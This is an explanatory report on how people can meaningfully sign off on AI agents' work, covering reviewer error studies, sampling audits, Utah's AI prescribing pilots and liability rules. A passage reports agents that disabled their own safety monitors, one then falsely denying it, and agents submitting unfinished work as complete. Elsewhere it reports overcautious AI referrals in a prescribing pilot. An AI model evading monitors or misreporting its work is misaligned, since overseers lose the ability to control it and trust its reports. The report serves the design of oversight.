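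Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well programmers check AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. They showed 86 programmers a set of assertions, half of them wrong, and asked whether each one described the program correctly. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions rightly but only 49% of the wrong ones, about what chance would give, and they were equally confident about both.

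### Figures from company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on a task closer to accounting. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Participants believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and inserted several kinds of errors.

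Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures counted. A reviewer of the manufacturer's accounts might similarly notice a mistyped total but miss a sale recorded a month too early.

| Reviewers | Share of items that were faulty | Share of faults caught |
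|---|---:|---:|
| 20 doctors checking drafted replies | 22% | 33% |
| 36 people checking an agent's code | 33% silently, 33% visibly | 39% of silent defects |
| 86 programmers judging assertions | 50% | 49% |
| 2,784 online workers checking figures | 57% of the last seven | 31–82%, by type of error |

The researchers chose how hard the errors were to find, so the percentages are not a ranking of professions. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

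### Why errors get past reviewers

Clumsy wording or a gap in the reasoning may show where a colleague was unsure, but an AI system presents a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, inaccurate or incomplete explanations made programmers more confident than no explanation did. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that doctors who saw a misleading answer often did no better than before, or did worse. It also reports that showing them the model's reasoning did not help, though that estimate is very imprecise.

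Faults are also much rarer in practice than in these experiments. If 3% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer has a 54% chance of seeing 20 good ones in a row (0.97²⁰), and may reasonably come to expect the next to be good too. Biro and colleagues suggested that reviewers came to expect good drafts even in their study, where more than one draft in five was wrong. They could not confirm this because they did not vary the number of faulty drafts.

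Many reviewers have no independent way to reach the answer. To check an AI's answer of "stomach bug", a doctor must work out the diagnosis from the patient's message, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An agent makes checking easier if it gives the page and line of a delivery receipt beside each invoice, but not if it writes a persuasive paragraph about why the invoices are right.

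Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposed framework for managing teams that use AI, argues that companies adopt AI to free their most skilled people but need those same people to check its work properly. Bara offers no data on how often this happens.

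### Whether warnings, bonuses or liability help

A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. If the effect fades that quickly, failures will do little to keep a reviewer alert when only one output in 33 is wrong.

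Feedback on their own results may help people more, though most real signers get none. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the last three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice could explain part of the gain.

Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was small and most people could not expect to win it, but the researchers also suggest that participants were already doing their best. If so, a larger reward or a heavier penalty would not have helped them with errors they did not understand.

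Requiring extra work from people who reported an error had a clearer effect. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong let more errors through than those who only had to mark it. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Managers who must investigate and write up every exception have a similar reason not to find any.

None of these experiments made reviewers sign for their work and answer for mistakes, which is what a certification rule would do. Some older research suggests this could help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people supervising an automated system made fewer automation-bias errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability,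 the task and the interface.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this. It found much weaker automation bias when experts did tasks that matched their real work. It suggests that many participants in other studies, often online workers judging matters they had no stake in, lacked an incentive to check. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment are a counterexample, since answering patients was part of their job. Researchers could test whether accountability improves checking by repeating that experiment and having half the doctors sign for each reply and explain any missed error to a senior colleague.

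#### Deciding before seeing the answer

A company can also require reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's, which makes them rely on the AI less. But people like and trust such designs less than ones that show the AI's answer straight away, according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026). *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* adds that compulsory checking takes scarce time, can become a formality, and may leave people more attached to a mistaken first view. It would also remove much of the saving from using AI, so a company could afford it only for the most important decisions.

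### When there is too much to check

People signed far more than they could check long before AI agents existed. In 2010, Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. Many were affidavits in which he told a court that he had personal knowledge of the borrower's debt, although he had not checked the records himself. If he worked 21 eight-hour days a month and did nothing else, he had about one minute per document. The practice became known as robo-signing. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

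Doctors at the health insurer Cigna worked faster still. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that they had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna covered for it, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. This took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, whereas spending a minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours. Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment.

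The signatures on Stephan's affidavits and Cigna's denials were no evidence that the documents were correct. A borrower who was behind on payments may still have owed exactly what the affidavit said, and many of the denials may have been right under Cigna's policies.

#### An illustration with 400 outputs a day

Suppose the manufacturer's AI agents produce 400 outputs a day, such as journal entries, reconciliations and letters to customers, and 3% are faulty. One accountant has to sign for them all without knowing which 12 are wrong.

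A proper check takes ten minutes, so checking 400 outputs takes about 67 hours. An eight-hour day without breaks allows 1.2 minutes for each. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, even the people who missed the silent defects spent nearly five times as long on each task. If the accountant catches 30% of the faults at 1.2 minutes each, they sign about 8 faulty outputs a day, or some 2,100 in a year of 250 working days.

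A customer then learns very little from the signature. If the accountant never rejects a good output, the review lowers the share of faulty outputs from 3% to 2.1% (8.4 of the roughly 396 that go out).

Suppose the company hired more reviewers, and ten-minute checks caught 80% of faults instead of 30%. The longer checks would stop six more faulty outputs a day but take about 59 more hours of work. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $5,900 a day, or nearly $1,000 for each additional fault caught. If a typical fault costs the company $200 to fix, managers who care only about cost will prefer the quick review, and a rule that requires only a signature would allow it.

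With better agents, fewer faults would get through even if people paid less attention. If the fault rate fell to 1% and detection fell to 10%, 3.6 faulty outputs a day would get through instead of 8.4. Customers would be better off, although the accountant would contribute almost nothing.

#### Letting software review first

AI can do some of the checking too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on known bugs in software projects. People had found half of the bugs before the code went into the main version, and the other half came to light only afterwards. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs caught early and 64.2% of those that had got past human reviewers.

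People still find things that agents miss. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs that coding agents found with bugs that the software's maintainers had fixed. Of the bugs maintainers had fixed, 10.8% appeared only in a specific environment, compared with 0.7% of those the agents found. The agents were better at finding logical errors that made a program subtly wrong. An accountant might similarly catch an error that an agent missed because they know that one warehouse dates its shipping records differently, but only if they have enough time to think about it.

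### Whether an agent can vouch for its own work

A certifying officer who cannot check everything relies on statements from lower-level managers. Similarly, a person who signs for an AI agent's work might ask the agent to confirm that it followed its instructions and found no problems.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two of its own agents that had weakened the systems monitoring them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent removed its monitor while copying code from another project. It then told the human programmer that it had not, a denial that ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reported. The other agent, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. OpenAI could not say whether the agents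 had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

The reason for the agent's false denial makes little difference to someone relying on the report. If the programmer had treated the denial as a sub-certification, the file would have contained a clear, specific and false assurance. OpenAI knew it was false because it had other evidence of what the agent had done.

Outright false statements may be rare, but agents also submit unfinished work as if it were complete. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites tests of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found it had solved the problem in only 44% of them. Jarmak recommends marking a job as complete only on independent evidence, never on the agent's own report alone.

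A human sub-certifier may know things that are not in the files, such as that a clerk was away in December. An agent's report usually draws on the same data and understanding of the task as its work. If the agent mistakes an order date for a shipping date, it will match the invoices wrongly and then, because of the same mistake, report that they match. A second agent built on the same model could misread the dates the same way.

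An agent's report can still help a person check its work. The agent could list which invoices it failed to match, what it assumed about the dates and where it found each shipping record. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* proposes that agents also state the condition under which their conclusion should be reversed. For the manufacturer, that might be "these totals are wrong if any listed machine left the warehouse after 31 December", which the accountant can test against delivery receipts. A log that a separate system keeps and the agent cannot edit is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own summary.

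### Proofs that a computer can check

Some AI-generated work can be checked without trusting either the agent or a signer. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks each step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem holds as written, even if the author was an AI agent with a record of cheating. The program applies the same rules to the last step of a million-step proof as to the first, no matter how many correct proofs it has already checked.

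Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose the manufacturer wants proof that its December sales are real and writes the rule "every December invoice has a matching shipping record". A program could verify this even for the false invoices, because by late January the machines have shipped and have shipping records. The rule should have required a shipping date on or before 31 December.

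Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that people will often overlook such mistakes, since assertions are short formal statements of this kind. One of their examples was a program that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a set distance. The AI-written assertion ignored pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject the correct answer for a list containing the same number twice. The error is one condition in a single line of code, and it looks sensible at first glance.

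But one rule can cover thousands of outputs. The manufacturer's accountant and auditor could spend a day arguing over the rule for shipping dates and testing it on awkward cases, then let software apply it to every invoice. The software would still depend on accurate shipping records, which no proof can guarantee. Much of what officers certify also cannot be reduced to such a rule, including how many customers will fail to pay and whether the accounts as a whole give a fair picture.

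## What a sign-off rule for AI agents would need

Even when software can apply a precise rule to every invoice, a person has to decide whether the rule is right and whether the rest of the accounts are fit to use. Suppose the manufacturer's agent prepares the accounts every month, producing 8,000 outputs such as journal entries and reconciliations, and the controller signs for all of them. A sign-off rule would set out what the controller must do before signing and who is responsible for mistakes.

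Nobody appears to have tested such a rule as a whole. Experiments and accounting research support some of its parts, while others are based on analogy with older professions.

### What the signature should state

The controller could certify a result, such as "these accounts are correct", or a process, such as "I compared every December sale above $50,000 with a delivery receipt". Experiments give some support to each. Most signers don't find out quickly whether the accounts were right, which favours certifying a process, unless the company gives them faster feedback by having someone recheck a sample of the agent's work within days.

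The experiments on accountability suggest that the controller should know the wording before the month begins. The case for specific wording is weaker and rests mainly on analogy with Florida's new verification for court filings and the tailored questions on some sub-certification forms. A specific statement is at least easier to disprove, because an investigator can look for the delivery receipts.

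### What the signer should see

The agent's own report that everything matched is poor evidence. OpenAI found that one of its agents had falsely denied removing a monitor. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that regulators should rely instead on records that the surrounding system captures while the agent works. The controller would therefore rely on a log of the shipping records the agent opened and the results of tests that someone else designed.

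An experiment with software supports the separate tests. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had an AI model write three small programs, including a room-booking service, and tests for each. They measured how many of 46 planted faults the tests caught. The model's own tests caught 85.1% on average. The same model, starting afresh without the earlier conversation or tests, wrote tests that caught 95.4%. The first set had gaps because the model's code handled some subtle cases correctly but the model never tested them, so a later change could have broken them unnoticed.

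The two sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults, so the gain came from the other 12. A verifier from a different developer did no better than the model's own tests, though this comparison covered only one pair of models. The model never misread its instructions in this study, so the result doesn't show whether a second copy would catch a shared misreading, which is the error it is least likely to catch. The result may therefore offer only limited reassurance to a company that buys all its agents from one developer.

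#### Approving the specification instead of the code

Sion and April's framework does not require anyone to read all the code. Before the agent starts work, a person approves a "Verification Contract", which lists what the finished program must do and what evidence would demonstrate it. A separate agent then runs the tests. It reports any failure to the agent that built the program but withholds the tests, so the builder cannot tailor its work to them. The person then receives a report of what passed, what failed and what nobody verified, and decides whether to accept the remaining risks.

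The manufacturer's contract might count a sale towards December only if the machine left the warehouse by 31 December, and require the evidence to include the haulage company's receipts. The report might list sales through overseas agents as untested. The controller would then have to investigate those sales or knowingly accept the risk. The contract grows with the number of requirements, not the number of invoices, so one person can still read it when the company doubles in size.

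Sion and April tested only the agents' part of this arrangement. Nobody in the study approved a contract or read a report, so it is unknown whether people make better decisions this way. Every finished program was correct, so the study could not measure how often the process would stop a bad one. The strictest version blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases, mostly because the researchers' own software had failed to run some of the tests properly. After they fixed this, it still blocked 8. A controller who sees that many false alarms might start to ignore them.

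### How much one person may sign, and when to refuse

People with too little time miss more errors, so there is good reason to limit how much one person signs, but the experiments don't show what the limit should be. A company could find its own limit by planting known errors in the queue and recording how many the reviewer catches. Airport security services do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. If the manufacturer's accountant catches 80% of planted errors at 40 entries a day and 30% at 400, the company knows how reliable the accountant's sign-off is at each pace.

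A sign-off rule can also require fewer signatures. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system that would let AI agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions automatically but stop them for human confirmation before high-risk or irreversible ones. An accountant can reverse a draft journal entry before the books close, but may never recover a payment to a fraudulent supplier. These categories need careful definition, because each of the manufacturer's false December invoices was an ordinary, reversible entry, but together they overstated the year's profit by a quarter.

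The controller also needs to be able to refuse. This argument rests on analogy with two other certifiers. The engineer in responsible charge shapes the design before sealing it, and the Qualified Person can reject one batch of medicine without closing the factory. The manufacturer could similarly divide its accounts so that the controller could reject the warehouse sales without holding up the payroll figures.

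Farrag and Saber point out that the EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The Act does not list preparing company accounts as a high-risk use, but the requirement would suit an accounting agent too. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in smaller companies, warns against using staff as "formally responsible but practically powerless" liability buffers for badly designed systems.

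### Who tests the signatures

Independent testing has the strongest evidence behind it, because auditors who tested companies' controls found many weaknesses that managers had missed or underrated. For the monthly accounts, someone who does not report to the controller, such as an internal auditor, could redo a random sample of the agent's outputs from the original documents.

Suppose 1% of the outputs are faulty. The chance that a random sample of *n* outputs contains no fault is 0.99ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the auditor needs a sample large enough that a 1% rate would produce a clean result no more than 5% of the time:

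0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

To support the claim, the auditor must redo 299 outputs and find no faults. If the sample contains one fault, the auditor would need 473 outputs to support the same claim. The required number rises steeply as the standard gets stricter.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3% | 99 | 17 hours |
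| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the company. A sample of 299 supports the same conclusion about 8,000 outputs as about 80,000, so re-performance takes less work per output as the agent does more, whereas reading every output does not.

The arithmetic holds only if the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, ruling out a 1% fault rate takes 598 clean outputs. The controller must not choose the sample, and the agent must not be able to tell which outputs the auditor will check. Nobody should redraw the sample until it comes out clean, because with a true fault rate of 1%, someone who drew 20 separate samples would have a 64% chance of getting at least one without a fault.

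A rate below 1% still allows nearly 80 faults among 8,000 outputs, and one of them could be in a $2 million sale. The auditor should therefore check every very large entry as well as the random sample.

### Protecting exceptions and setting the penalty

The company should not penalize the controller for reporting a problem or make reporting it extra work. Companies that had disclosed weak controls fared worse after a restatement than those that had not, and online workers who had to correct each error they flagged let more errors through. Both findings are evidence for this rule, though neither study involved AI agents and signatures together. The company could let the controller flag an entry in a few seconds and have someone else correct it. It should also record false alarms without counting them against the person who raised them.

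The evidence on penalties is thinner. A penalty deters signers only to the extent that they expect to face it, and the SEC's record suggests that most signers of false certifications are never penalised. Random re-performance and good logs would make discovery much more likely, so a smaller penalty, such as a lost bonus, might be enough. That conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than a trial. It would be fairest to penalise the controller for certifying checks that nobody had done, and the company if the accounts were wrong even though the controller had done the checks. The controller's penalty should not depend on whether the accounts turned out to be wrong, since a controller who skipped the checks may have been lucky.

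### Three ways to sign for the monthly accounts

Suppose 240 of the agent's 8,000 outputs (3%) are faulty. The manufacturer could choose a signature alone, a signature with a logged review, or a signature backed by independent tests and by redoing a random sample of the work.

If the rule requires only a signature, the controller reads the finished accounts for two hours and certifies that they are correct. The totals look plausible, so the controller catches none of the 240 faults. If a customer or regulator later finds one, the signature shows who certified the accounts but not what they did to check them.

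In a logged review, the system records which documents an accountant opened, for how long, and what changed. Reviewing all the outputs at 1.2 minutes each takes the accountant 160 hours. If the accountant catches 30% of the faults, as in the earlier illustration, 168 remain. Anyone who checked the log could see that the review was hurried.

Existing logs often contain less than this. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review but not whether they approved the change. They also cite a study of three software projects by McIntosh and colleagues, which found more defects after release in parts of the code that reviewers had discussed little. A log could help a company find those parts, though a long review can still be a poor one.

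With independent testing, software the agent did not write first compares every entry with outside records. Suppose this stops half the faults, leaving 120, or 1.5% of the outputs. An internal auditor then redoes 299 random outputs at ten minutes each, which takes about 50 hours. If redoing a faulty output reveals the fault 80% of the time, the auditor has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor finds one, the controller would refuse to sign until someone had found the cause and corrected the other entries it affected.

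| | Bare signature | Logged review | Independent tests and re-performance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff time each month | 2 hours | 160 hours | about 50 hours, plus upkeep of the tests |
| Faults left before any repair | 240 | 168 | about 116 |
| Does the controller learn the fault rate? | No | No | Approximately |
| Can an investigator see what the signer did? | No | Partly | Yes, if the company keeps the results |

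The figures are invented, and a company with poor tests could do worse. In a real company, too, the sample would measure the remaining faults, whereas a reviewer who finds 72 errors does not know whether another 20 or 200 got through. Re-performance also works only where there is a right answer to compare with. Two competent accountants can disagree about how many customers will fail to pay, so for estimates the controller would have to certify a method, and a logged review may be the best check available.

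The cheapest combination might be a logged review of the estimates and the largest entries, with testing and sampling for the rest.

### Utah's staged review

Utah is testing a rule that reduces human involvement as evidence accumulates. The state lets companies test AI services under temporary exemptions from its licensing laws. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that Nolla Health had received permission to prescribe acne treatments under three stages of physician review. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the app can choose only from approved topical treatments.

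ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. Two doctors separately approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The app then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app refers to a doctor. The company can move to the next stage only with 95% agreement from doctors, no serious harm to patients and the state's written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

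The stages include too few patients to judge rare harms reliably. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same calculation as for the accounts. If none of the first 500 does, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Those limits are tolerable for an acne cream, which is unlikely to cause serious harm, but not for a drug that can kill. If the app later issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would take about three months to reach 299 prescriptions.

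The agreement target is demanding. An app whose prescriptions doctors would approve 90% of the time has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% in 100 cases. But the doctors apparently see the app's choice before giving their own opinion, so high agreement could mean that the prescriptions are good or that the doctors are deferring to the app. Nolla could find out which by having one of the two doctors choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice.

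In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. After five months, doctors had agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In most of the other cases, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. The state's AI office called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome", and a company should treat a controller's false alarms the same way.

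Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But reviewing only a sample of cases loses less than this suggests if doctors who review every case stop paying attention. The greater danger is that the product changes after it has passed the early stages. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned that developers may be able to make significant changes without the scrutiny that preceded approval. The count should restart with each new model, since 500 good prescriptions from the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

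### The signer as scapegoat

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the companies behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe but kept the reactor running. Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment,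 while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

An accountant who signs for 400 outputs a day could easily end up in the same position, and a rule that merely named the accountant would make this worse. A better rule could reduce the danger by punishing signers only for failing to do the checks they had certified, and by holding the company responsible for setting an impossible workload. Planted errors would also help, because if the company's own records show that reviewers catch 30% of faults at that pace, it cannot plausibly blame one accountant for missing a particular fault.

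Logs can protect the accountant by showing how little time the company allowed, but the company could also use them to argue that the accountant read too quickly. Which side prevails would depend on who controls the logs, so the accountant should have a right to a copy.

### Whether a signature lets companies off

A company might also try to shift its own liability to the signer, and the developer might point to the customer's duty to check, which the terms of several coding tools already impose. A sign-off rule should therefore explicitly bar both companies from using a signature as a defence.

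US law mostly supports this approach. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that a California law enacted in 2025 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Employers can also be liable for what their employees do at work. But the California law preserves other defences, including comparative fault, under which a court divides the blame, so a developer could still argue that the manufacturer's controller should have caught the error.

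Utah's agreements show how a government can address this in writing. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that, for the renewal pilot, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company kept to its contract. Mello thought that contract was unclear about who would be accountable for injuries. The later agreement with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from disclaiming liability to users for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also lets state-vetted auditors examine the results. Neither pilot requires doctors to approve each prescription indefinitely, so responsibility shifts towards the company as they stop doing so.

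#### Holding only the company responsible

A simpler alternative would drop the personal signature and make the company pay for faulty work. The company chooses the agent, decides how many people check it and has the money to compensate customers. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* goes further and recommends strict liability, which means the company pays even if nobody was careless. Rules based on what a signer knew give people a reason to stay ignorant, and strict liability removes that reason.

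The weakness of company liability is that the people who could stop a mistake may not bear the cost. Shareholders would pay the manufacturer's fine, perhaps years after the finance chief who cut the checking budget had left. A named signer gives at least one person a reason to object at the time. How much this adds is uncertain. Audit partners are the nearest comparison, because their firms were already liable before the partners were named. Once they were named, audits seemed to improve in Britain but showed little change in the Netherlands or the US. A personal signature is therefore better treated as a modest addition to the company's liability than as a replacement for it.

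#### Auditing the developer

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to have independent audits every year. The measure, signed in July, is the first such state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An audit of a developer can examine things that no customer sees, including how the developer tests a model and responds to dangerous behaviour. If the auditor finds a flaw, thousands of customers may benefit. But the audit will not show that one of the manufacturer's warehouses dates its shipping records differently, or whether the controller looked at the accounts. It could justify trusting the model more, and so checking a smaller sample, only if it covered the kind of work the company uses the model for.

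Experience in accounting also suggests that somebody must check the auditors. More than 20 years after Congress created the PCAOB, its inspectors still find serious faults in many of the audits they review. If Illinois requires audits but nobody inspects them, it may get more signatures of unknown quality.

### Slower work and better models

Review has drawbacks that its supporters can overlook. About three months into the renewal pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The state had recorded no serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits, since it planned to measure most of them in later stages. Overcautious referrals made up about 9% of all requests. Delays can harm patients who run out of blood pressure tablets while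 waiting for a doctor.

According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April expressing concerns about the pilot. They wanted the state to suspend it. The state answered that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, so the slow early stages may have kept the pilot from being suspended. For the manufacturer, random re-performance need not delay routine entries, because the auditor can draw the sample before the books close and hold up only those entries.

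Human review gets harder as models improve, because faults become rarer. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, an accountant who reads 400 a day will see a fault about every two and a half days and may catch few of them. Sampling also gets expensive at such a low fault rate. At some point, reading individual outputs costs more than it saves, and a rule requiring it would lead people to sign off without properly checking.

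A person would still have to decide what the agent should do. When Sion and April's verifiers read the specifications before seeing the code, they raised at least one open question in 91% of runs, even though the model's programs were all correct. One of the manufacturer's customers might pay for a machine in December and ask the warehouse to keep it until January. A flawless agent would record that sale as its instructions required, so whoever approves the instructions has to decide whether the sale belongs in this year's profit.
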